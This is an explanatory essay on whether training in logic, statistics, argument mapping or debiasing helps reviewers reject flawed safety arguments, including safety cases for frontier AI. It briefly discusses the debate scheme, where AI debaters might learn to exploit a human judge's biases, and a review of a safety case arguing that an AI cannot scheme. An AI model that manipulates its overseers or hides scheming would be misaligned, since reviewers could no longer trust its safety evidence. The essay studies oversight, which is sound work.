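# Can People Be Trained to Reject Flawed Safety Arguments?

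## What counts as a flawed safety argument, and as reliably rejecting one?

A safety argument is a chain of claims and evidence meant to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is a documented, structured safety argument together with its evidence. Britain's nuclear industry has had safety cases since 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that have since adopted them.

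Safety cases appealed to people partly because, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of their own systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and proposes the same process for the most capable AI systems. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides whether to release the system. The case has to define "safe enough", state the conditions under which the argument holds, and give the argument and the evidence. The system is assumed to be unsafe at the start, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made safety cases part of their safety policies.

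All this depends heavily on the reviewer. Almost nobody has directly tested whether training in logic, statistics, debiasing or adversarial review makes people better at reviewing safety arguments. Most of the evidence comes from people doing related work, such as peer reviewers and mathematicians checking proofs.

It is also unclear whether safety cases do what their users hope. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are at risk of "paper safety", where the document is only a rubber stamp for a decision. Aerospace engineers can call a system safe because of choices they made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. On this account, AI developers have mostly waited until the model exists and then argued that their tests found nothing bad.

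### An example, and how it can fail

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI coding assistant and has to show that criminals will not get much out of it. Cut to the bone, its safety argument might run like this (the example is invented):

- Claim: selling the assistant to the public will not noticeably raise the risk of break-ins to company networks.
- Evidence: working alone, the assistant attempted 40 break-in exercises and failed every one.
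- Inference: an assistant that cannot complete such exercises is no real use to someone attempting a break-in, so selling it does not raise the risk.

The argument reads well enough, but suppose the assistant completed two exercises that a faulty scoring script marked as failures. The argument then rests on a false premise. A reviewer who sees only the written case can't discover this, however skilled they are at logic, because the evidence is in the test logs.

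Even if the 40 failures are real, they are weak evidence for a claim about what the assistant cannot do. If its true success rate were 7%, it would still fail 40 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the test cannot comfortably rule out a rate that high. Across thousands of users, that rate would mean many successful break-ins. A reviewer needs little more than some statistics to see this.

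Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The exercises tested the assistant working alone, but the claim is about people working with it. A criminal who already knows most of the steps may need help with only one, and an assistant that fails every complete exercise might still provide that help.

The developer also left out the hazard that the assistant may write insecure code into its customers' software, which attackers could exploit without ever using the assistant. And if the tested version had no internet access but the version on sale does, the test didn't cover the product that the safety claim is about.

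Real safety cases contain similar flaws. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in three published cases. One concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Its writers gave four premises to show that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one concerned validity. The other three said that various parts of the training programme had been specified. In a second case, the writers argued that European airspace as a whole was safe by considering each region separately, and overlooked what can go wrong when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also found evidence that fell short of the claim it was cited for, this time in a safety case for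 AI. Google DeepMind had cited literature for a premise about how much an AI must understand of its own situation before it could cause severe harm. The sources supported, at most, the weaker claim that such understanding comes in degrees and matters for safety.

Safety engineers use the word defeater for any reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an argument. A standard way to write one is with "unless": the drone's battery holds enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is out of calibration. This example comes from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), in which Gohar, Hunter and colleagues sorted defeaters from the literature into seven broad categories. One category is logical fallacies. Others cover operating conditions that differ from what the designers assumed, such as stronger wind or a misconfigured sensor, and evidence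 that is weaker than it looks. The sample was small, six safety arguments drawn from ten papers, and the categories overlap, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the list suggests a limit on what a logic course could do by itself, because someone who knows every named fallacy but nothing about drones will not think to ask about the battery monitor.

### Persuasive, sound, true

An argument is persuasive if it gets people to accept its conclusion. Whether it does depends on both the argument and the reader.

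Whether an argument is sound does not depend on who reads it. Logicians define soundness for deductive arguments, in which true premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Safety arguments are seldom deductive. Greenwell and colleagues point out that a purely deductive argument could be put into formal notation for a machine to check, while an argument about how a real system behaves in a messy environment mostly cannot. A looser definition is therefore more useful here: a safety argument is sound if its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as the developer claims. Under this definition, a sound safety argument can have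 a false conclusion. If a developer correctly shows that a system is 99% likely to be harmless, the system may still turn out to be harmful.

Conversely, the coding assistant might be harmless even though the scoring script was broken and the inference was bad. A reviewer who rejects the argument is saying that the developer has not shown the system to be safe, not that the system is dangerous. Greenwell and colleagues therefore declined to judge the safety of the systems whose arguments they had faulted.

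A reviewer's task is difficult because an argument can be persuasive without being sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first defines a fallacy, as a working definition, as an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". An argument often seems better because of the reader's own opinions. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, can affect both the developer and the reviewer of a safety case. Developers who write their own case usually believe in their system and have a financial stake in it, and a reviewer who shares their belief will read weak evidence generously. One proposed remedy is to search deliberately for defeaters, but Gohar and colleagues note that this search depends on the analyst's judgement and creativity, so the same bias can affect it too.

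Reviewers are hard to score because whether an argument is sound is a separate question from whether its conclusion is true. Waiting to see whether the system causes harm therefore does not settle whether a reviewer judged the argument correctly. Comparing reviewers does not settle it either, because they can disagree widely. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, two of the four authors independently read the case on aircraft separation and flagged 15 and 18 fallacies, but only four were the same. The true disagreement was somewhat smaller, because one of them stopped marking a bad inference after its first few appearances and the other marked it every time. On a third case, about storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, one reviewer found three fallacies and the other found none. After discussion, they decided that one of the three was good reasoning. Experimenters therefore often plant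 known flaws, called seeded errors, in a document and count how many the reviewers find. This gives a clear score, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### Measuring a reviewer

Measuring how reliably a reviewer rejects flawed arguments requires both the detection rate, which is the share of flawed arguments the reviewer catches, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound arguments the reviewer wrongly rejects. The detection rate is nearly useless by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

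Psychologists have a standard way of putting the two together, which they call signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a clear account of it. Imagine that every argument leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Flawed arguments leave more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap: some flawed arguments look fine and some sound ones look fishy. The reviewer rejects an argument when the doubt passes a certain level, the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold means more rejections of both kinds. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average doubt for flawed arguments and the average doubt for sound ones, in standard deviations:

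d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Proportions below one half give negative values, so z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed arguments from sound ones.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of flawed arguments and rejects 20% of sound ones before a training course, and the figures rise to 80% and 40% afterwards. The reviewer has become stricter but no better at telling the two kinds of argument apart, because d′ is about 1.1 both before the course (0.25 + 0.84) and after it (0.84 + 0.25). The course organisers could still truthfully advertise that detection rose by a third.

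The course may still have been useful. Suppose 30 out of 100 arguments are flawed. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a course that raised detection to 80% and left false rejections at 20%.

| | Before | After: stricter only | After: better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments caught, of 30 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Sound arguments rejected, of 70 | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| Arguments accepted | 68 | 48 | 62 |
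| Flawed share of those accepted | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Strictness alone cuts the flawed share of accepted arguments from about 18% to 12.5%, but also doubles the number of sound arguments rejected. The stricter reviewer accepts 6 fewer flawed arguments and rejects 14 more sound ones, so the change is worthwhile if accepting a flawed argument is more than about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. For a system that could do serious damage, it may be far worse than that. But nobody needed a course to get this result, because an instruction to be stricter might have produced it in less time.

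Instructions do seem to work that way. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of the "reasonable doubt" instruction changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Confusing this willingness with this ability also leads people to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items later in a shift, usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has drifted and not because their eyesight has worsened. A remedy for tired eyes would not correct that drift.

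d′ is independent of the threshold only if doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of argument, and researchers cannot check this from accept-or-reject verdicts alone. It is better to ask reviewers to rate their doubt on a scale, because each point on the scale can then be treated as a threshold. Plotting the detection rate against the false rejection rate at each threshold gives a curve. The area under that curve ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and it requires fewer assumptions than d′.

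Research on misinformation shows why this matters. *Bad News* is a browser game in which people pretend to spread misinformation in order to learn the tricks. Early studies found that players trusted fake headlines less afterwards, and the researchers counted this as success. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game using the kind of curve just described. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, players had become more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones, but no better at telling true from fake.

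The dispute is still open. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found the opposite: games and videos both improved discrimination, with no general rise in suspicion. Two months later, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, followed up an Indian study of 1,002 people that had shown a clear gain. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their 150 participants, the gain disappeared. But a sample of 150 is too small to rule out a slight improvement, which a pool of 37,025 could detect. Rating headlines is also very different from reviewing a safety case, so neither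 result is much of a guide to how trainable safety reviewers are. Separating discrimination from general suspicion still matters, though, because a training study that reports only how many flaws people caught has not shown that their judgement improved.

### Where the question came from

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, the question goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), an essay by two OpenAI researchers that discusses a training scheme called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the systems for winning. The hope is that the honest debater will win, because it can point out the flaw in a dishonest argument even when the judge would never have found it alone.

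That only works if the judge recognises the flaw once somebody points it out. When they wrote the essay, Irving and Askell did not know whether people are good enough judges. They guessed that debate would reduce biases and add reasoning power for a judge above some level of ability. Below that level, the systems would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A judge with a strong confirmation bias, for example, might accept misleading evidence and then refuse to hear why it was wrong. They said the threshold was only an intuition and might differ between questions.

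Irving and Askell's own informal trials gave mixed results. In one game, two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge saw none of it except a single pixel that each debater could reveal at the end. The honest player won most of the time, though Irving and Askell were unsure how much that proved. In another trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice and correct the mistake. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate, which fixed that particular problem. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that a sound argument can lose for a reason unrelated to the judge's logic.

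Irving and Askell listed questions they wanted social scientists to answer. They asked how skilled people are as judges without training, whether good judges can be identified, and whether people improve with practice, debiasing or formal training such as argument mapping (drawing an argument as a diagram of claims and reasons). They also asked whether skill in one field carries over to another. Psychologists call the use of a trained skill on problems or in settings unlike those of the training "transfer". Irving and Askell noted that expertise often fails to transfer, but thought that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer even when knowledge of a subject does not.

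Irving and Askell were optimistic because of evidence from forecasting. Some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, and a short training in probability improved people's forecasts even one to two years later. They suggested that one could perhaps find or train "superjudges" in the same way. A reviewer is in a somewhat worse position than a forecaster, who eventually learns what happened, because the reviewer may never learn which arguments were sound. Irving and Askell recognised this problem and proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and working towards questions that nobody can yet answer.

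## Does studying logic, mathematics or statistics make people better judges of arguments?

Plato thought arithmetic made even dull people quicker at everything else. For centuries European schools taught Latin, logic and mathematics partly because educators believed these subjects were general training for the mind. Psychologists call this idea the theory of formal discipline. If it were true, a developer or regulator could send its safety reviewers on a logic course and expect them to judge any safety case better.

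In the early 1900s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike tested the idea and found little support for it. For example, people who practised estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape got little better at estimating the areas of others. Most psychologists then considered the question settled. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) recount this history and argue that psychologists gave up too early, based on a few narrow tasks.

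### Logic and mathematics

The best-known test of logical reasoning is the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on the front and a number on the back, show A, B, 4 and 7. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule "if there is a vowel on the front, there is an even number on the back" holds.

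The answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4, a tempting choice, could break the rule, because consonants can have even numbers too. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, only about 20% of people solved the puzzle.

Reviewers can face the same problem. Suppose a developer claims that if a model is dangerous, its test will flag it. To check this, a reviewer has to look at models already known to be dangerous and at models the test did not flag. Looking at flagged models cannot disprove the claim, just as turning over the 4 cannot disprove the rule about the cards.

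People do much better when the rule is familiar. If every sales receipt over $20 needs a signature on the back, they easily see that they must check the large receipts and the unsigned ones. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued that people have a ready-made way of thinking about permissions and obligations, which they normally use instead of formal logic. In their experiment, about 60% of people solved an abstract version of the puzzle when the rule read like a permission: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P.

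On this account, a logic course teaches rules that people seldom use. Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues tested this in *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning* (1986). About 40 hours of teaching on the logic of "if" produced no significant improvement on four selection tasks, but a brief lesson on how obligations work helped, especially with problems that people could read as obligations.

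This result is weaker evidence against logic courses than it looks. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, point out that some psychologists doubt whether the selection task measures reasoning about "if" at all. Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, gave students on a formal logic course a more sophisticated test, and only those who had encountered logic before improved. Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, found that undergraduate logic courses carried over to a range of verbal reasoning problems. Logic teaching can therefore work, but a single introductory course may do nothing for a beginner.

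Studying mathematics seems to change how people reason even when nobody mentions logic. Attridge and Inglis tested pupils at five English schools at the beginning and end of a year of A-levels, the courses that pupils choose at 16. Of those who took both tests, 44 were studying mathematics and 38 English literature but not mathematics. The pupils judged 32 short arguments about cards. The examples below all start from the rule "if there is a T on the card, there is a 7 on it".

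| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? | Change in how often mathematics pupils accepted it (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a T | There is a 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
| There is no 7 | There is no T | Yes | −0.45 |
| There is a 7 | There is a T | No | −0.47 |
| There is no T | There is no 7 | No | −0.61 |

The mathematics pupils got better at rejecting both invalid arguments. They also became more likely to reject a valid one, the argument from "no 7" to "no T". Their overall accuracy still rose by about half a standard deviation, while the literature pupils did not change significantly. Attridge and Inglis think school algebra is responsible, because it consists largely of assuming something and working forwards from it. Pupils may come to feel that a rule about cards with a T does not apply to a card without a 7.

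This habit is a problem for a safety reviewer, because the argument from "no 7" to "no T" has the same form as one AI developers use to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that the model would pass a certain test if it had the ability, and that it failed the test, so it doesn't have the ability. A reviewer who distrusts this form will reject sound arguments along with flawed ones. Mastering the form still doesn't stop a reviewer from accepting an argument with a false premise. The argument about the coding assistant could easily take this form, and its flaw would be the premise that any assistant useful to criminals would pass the test.

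The pupils had chosen their own subjects, and those who chose mathematics started the year with higher scores on an intelligence test. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for these scores. Attridge and Inglis still acknowledge that mathematics may have this effect only on people who want to study it. A reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America found the evidence in their later book convincing on one point, that studying mathematics helps students reject invalid inferences.

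### What people already believe and know

Attridge and Inglis used letters and numbers, about which nobody has any prior opinion. Opinions make the task harder. Take this syllogism (an argument with two premises and a conclusion):

- All mammals breathe air.
- Whales breathe air.
- Therefore, whales are mammals.

The premises and conclusion of the argument about whales are all true, but the conclusion does not follow. Crows breathe air too, and they aren't mammals. In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to accept invalid arguments because their conclusions are believable. A reviewer who already thinks a system is harmless may accept a bad argument for its harmlessness for the same reason.

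In three studies reported in *Individual Differences in Deductive Reasoning*, Newstead, Handley and colleagues (2004) found that people of higher intellectual ability judged syllogisms more accurately, especially when an argument's logic conflicted with the believability of its conclusion. This is a reason to choose reviewers carefully, but it does not show that teaching helps.

Telling people to ignore their beliefs does not reliably reduce belief bias. With arguments built on "if", people told to take the premises as true showed as much belief bias as people who were not, though people seem to have more deliberate control over it with syllogisms. Months of studying logic or mathematics would be much more training than an instruction, but tests that use letters and numbers cannot show whether such study would weaken belief bias.

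A reviewer can't set aside all prior knowledge, because judging whether an argument is sound includes judging whether its premises are true. Knowledge also helps with the logic itself. Anyone who thinks of crows can see that the whale argument fails, but in a technical field it may take an expert to think of a counterexample. Braithwaite and Rafferty (2025), in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, propose that this ability to come up with specific examples and classify them correctly is central to how knowledge affects deduction. Safety engineers do something similar when they look for defeaters.

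Knowing a subject does not automatically make people good at judging arguments. *Improving Critical Thinking Skills*, a 2022 study of teaching methods, cites work on neuroscience teaching in its introduction showing that students who understand more neuroscience are not necessarily better at recognising popular myths about the brain. The study puts more weight on practice in critical thinking, particularly with realistic scenarios.

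### Statistics

Training in statistics has a better record than training in logic. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people one idea, the law of large numbers. The larger a random sample is, the closer it is likely to be to the population it came from. Their first experiment involved 347 adults and high-school students from New Jersey, and the training session took 25 minutes. In the full version, people read four pages about sampling, watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in samples of 1, 4 and 25, and then worked through three everyday examples.

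Afterwards they wrote answers to 18 problems. In one, an old man who has played two slot machines for years tells a traveller called Keith that the left machine is fair and the right one is fixed. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes, does better on the right one, and concludes that the old man is wrong. A good answer is that a few minutes of play is a tiny sample compared with years of it.

People without training used some statistical idea in 42% of their answers, compared with 64% for people with the full training. People who saw only the urn or only the examples fell in between. A one-sentence reminder of the law made almost no difference (44%), so the training must have done more than remind people of it. Among answers that used statistics, the share that the researchers rated as good also rose, from 54% to 71%.

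Fong and colleagues also checked whether training led people to complain about small samples when the sample was large or its size was not the problem. On four of the seven questions that could reveal this, training made little or no difference. On the other three, about 16% of trained people made the mistake, compared with about 10% of untrained people. A rough calculation of d′ is less encouraging than Fong and colleagues' own reading of these results. Across all the groups, the share of statistical answers rose from 43% without training to 58% with it, and false alarms on the seven questions rose from about 6% to 9%. d′ was therefore about 1.4 without training and 1.6 with it, and much of the change came from a greater readiness to mention sample size. These figures combine rates from different sets of questions and ignore the better quality of the trained people's answers, so they probably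 understate the benefit of training somewhat.

Statistical training in one subject transferred to others. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, one group got no training. The other three learned from examples about games of chance, about measurable things such as sports results, or about matters of personal judgement such as choosing a college. All three trained groups used statistics more often than the untrained one, with no special advantage in the subject they had practised. Fong and colleagues warn against expecting such transfer everywhere, because the subjects were broad and the test came straight after the lesson.

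Their last experiment dealt with the problem of timing. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last, and pretended to be running a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. A good answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck, which seldom repeats. The share of statistical answers rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end, and from 50% to 70% on a similar question about batting averages.

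The course had no effect on students' answers to two other questions, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why. One of these questions asked students to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. Of the four questions, this one is most like reviewing a safety argument.

To measure the effect of graduate study, Lehman and colleagues gave a reasoning test to new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, and tested many of them again two years later. In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. The students had to pick the fact that would most weaken this defence. The right answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.

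Psychology and medical students improved substantially on questions about statistics and research methods, but law and chemistry students did not. All but the chemistry students improved on problems in the style of the selection task. A smaller comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles found similar results for psychology and chemistry students. Third-year students in the social branches of psychology got 64% of the statistics and methods questions right, compared with 41% for first-years. Psychology students in branches closer to biology showed no gain, but there were only 17 of them.

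Nobody assigned these students to their fields at random, but if the gains had come from age alone, the chemists should have improved too. Lehman and colleagues also confirmed in a separate study that taking the test twice did not raise scores. They think the gains came from practice with uncertain, messy cases. Medical students constantly hear about false positives and about habits that go together, such as smoking and drinking coffee. Law students practice reasoning about permissions and obligations. Chemists in their first two years of graduate school seldom deal with either kind of problem. A scientific degree therefore does not guarantee that a safety reviewer is skilled with statistical evidence.

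### Critical thinking courses and argument mapping

Many universities teach critical thinking directly. *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023) reports the results of a large meta-analysis of such teaching, published by Abrami and colleagues in 2015. The average gain was 0.39 standard deviations in studies that tested a single group before and after, 0.33 in studies that also had a comparison group, and 0.30 in true experiments, which assign people to groups at random. A gain of 0.30 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile, which is useful but not enough to turn a poor reviewer into a good one.

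Research on the effect of college as a whole is harder to interpret, because students also get older while they are there. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) quotes a 1987 review that concluded it is hard to separate the effect of college from "the maturational effects that occur despite college". Huber and Kuncel (2016), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, found that students' critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education, but that colleges that made a special effort to improve it across the curriculum did not necessarily produce any further long-term gain.

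Argument mapping has produced some of the more impressive results. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. The students took passages from philosophy papers and turned them into diagrams, roughly as follows:

1. Find the conclusion and put it in a box at the top.
2. Put each supporting claim in a box of its own underneath. Claims that only work together share a green bracket marked "because", and independent reasons get separate brackets.
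3. Work out what the author needs to assume but never says, and add it in a box with a dashed border.
4. Add objections under red brackets marked "however".

The third step looks especially useful for safety arguments. Anyone who mapped the argument for the coding assistant would have to write in a dashed box that the version on sale behaves like the version tested. They might then ask whether it does, but they would not learn from the map that the scoring script was broken.

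The seminar students mapped arguments in small groups in three-hour classes, spent about five and a half hours a week on further maps at home, and got detailed comments on drafts before handing them in. This comes to roughly 100 hours in total. Cullen and colleagues tested 105 seminar students and 56 other first-years with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the beginning, and the others 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, more than twice the average from the randomised experiments on critical thinking.

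Some of that gap may have other causes. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and low scorers tend to improve more on a second test. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues estimated the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions. They also could not assign students to the seminar at random. They recruited the comparison group largely from students who had wanted a place and not got one, which makes the groups more alike, but the groups may still have differed in ways nobody measured. The comparison group also did not get 100 hours of any other training in analysing arguments, so the improvement may have come from the practice and feedback, and students might have done just as well without the diagrams.

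The size of the measured gains also depends heavily on the test. Earlier studies of argument mapping mostly used a commercial critical-thinking test whose two versions share some questions. Cullen and colleagues cite recent research in which students took both that test and the LSAT questions, and gained only a third as much on the latter.

Newer evidence also appears favourable. According to Fairleigh Dickinson University, where one of the researchers works, a May 2026 meta-analysis of 14 studies found that argument-mapping software improved university students' critical thinking and writing. Short, focused teaching with the software worked better than using it throughout a course, which is encouraging for anyone who can't give reviewers 100 hours of training. But the gains were largest among people studying in a second language, so engineers working in their native language may benefit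 less.

### Short problems and long arguments

Most tests in this research consist of short problems with clear answers. Fong and colleagues allowed 80 minutes for 18 problems, or under five minutes each, and Lehman and colleagues' whole test took an hour at most. In both tests, each problem contained everything people needed in a few sentences. Fong and colleagues also told the people they had trained that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. A safety case reviewer gets no such hint and has to work out which of the case's many claims deserve suspicion.

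The disguised telephone survey removed the hint, and the Princeton study came closest to using arguments of a realistic length. Fifteen of the seminar students wrote essays on the same readings as students in a large philosophy lecture course. A grader who did not know who wrote each essay scored 81% of the seminar essays above the average essay from the lecture course. The seminar students understood the arguments better and presented them more accurately, and reviewers of long safety cases need to do both. But the study did not test whether students could find a flaw planted in the readings.

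## Does debiasing training change real decisions?

Debiasing training starts from the mistakes people habitually make, whereas courses in logic and statistics teach rules for reasoning well. According to a 2005 report to the American president, intelligence analysts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq were so sure the country had weapons of mass destruction that they often dismissed contrary evidence as probably false. A safety reviewer who already believes a system is safe can treat a worrying test result the same way.

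In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff listed four things debiasing training can do. It can warn people about a bias, explain which way the bias pushes their judgement, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them at length. Early attempts at it had little success. Some psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman, came to suspect that people learn to correct a bias when somebody prompts them and then forget to do so at work.

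Expertise does not seem to protect people from bias in general either. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites research showing that doctors are as likely as patients to change their choice of treatment when they hear death rates instead of survival rates. In other research it cites, philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent as other academics in their judgements about moral dilemmas.

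### Games and videos

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single short session could do better. An American intelligence research agency paid for the work and chose six biases it thought affected its analysts. The researchers recruited people in Pittsburgh and randomly assigned each to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game that took about an hour.

The video explains three biases, shows actors displaying them, and suggests remedies such as considering other explanations. In the game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a missing neighbour and must make decisions with little evidence. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player sees how biased their decisions were, then practises on new problems.

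The game teaches people about confirmation bias through three kinds of puzzle. The first is the four-card selection task. In the second, someone bakes a good cake using margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the player has to find out whether the honey made it good. The best test is to bake the cake again with sugar instead of honey and change nothing else. In the third, the player has to find out whether someone is an extravert, and learns to ask questions that would reveal an introvert.

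In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training and 196 of them took a follow-up test eight weeks later. The second experiment used a different game and video to teach people about three other biases. It had 238 people, and 192 of them took the follow-up test after 12 weeks. The table gives the reduction in each bias as an effect size. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

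| Bias | Game: straight after | Game: 8 or 12 weeks later | Video: straight after | Video: 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
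| Anchoring (relying too much on the first information) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

These effects are large for an hour of training, and some of them lasted. The game also reduced confirmation bias on three kinds of problem it had not taught. Oddly, after eight weeks the improvement was larger on these (0.65) than on the kinds people had practised (0.24), though the difference was not significant after adjusting for starting scores.

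Straight after the first experiment, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising biases and telling them apart, while people who had played the game scored 59. But the players committed the biases less. A reviewer who can name every bias may therefore still commit them. Morewedge and colleagues think the game reduced bias more because it gave players personal feedback and practice, which is plausible, but the game also took twice as long as the video.

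Neither experiment had an untrained group. Everyone took similar tests two or three times, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the questions. This doesn't bias the comparison between the game and the video, because both groups took the same tests.

### The racing case

The tests in Pittsburgh were also obviously tests. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the game changes decisions when nobody mentions bias. The business school HEC Paris offered the game to 318 graduate students as free training in managerial decision-making, and all but two signed up. In one of their ordinary courses, with different teachers, the students also had to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Because of the timetable, only some of them had played the game by then. Sellier and colleagues excluded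 26 students who were not certain that the case was new to them, which left 182 trained students and 108 untrained ones.

They had adapted the case from an exercise modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after taking off in cold weather in 1986. Each student leads a motor-racing team on a cold day and must choose between racing, which may lead to a very expensive engine failure, and withdrawing, which is certain to lose a good deal of money. The story and the possible winnings make racing look attractive. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed before, with seemingly no clear pattern. Another, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

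Similarly, in some flawed safety arguments, all the facts are in the file, but a reviewer has to look for evidence against the attractive conclusion.

Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate, though by a standard calculation the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points. The journal first printed an abstract that put the reduction at 29%, but the abstract now on its website gives 19%.

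The effect did not clearly fade over time. Among students who had played the game six or seven weeks before the case, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had played it within the previous 11 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The students picked their own training sessions, so the better decision-makers may have signed up for the earlier ones. The trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people stop to question an obvious answer, though the training game itself may have caused this. Sellier and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for these scores, grades and work experience. They also found it among the 50 students who played the game within a day before or after the case, who were probably much alike. In this group, half of the trained students chose to race, compared with 86% of the untrained ones. Selection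 therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result, although random assignment would have been better.

I would worry more about the case itself, which had only one version, and in that version the right answer was to withdraw.

If the game only made students warier, they would do better on the test without reading evidence any better. In a reviewer's terms, the detection rate rose from 28% to 41%, but nobody measured the false rejection rate.

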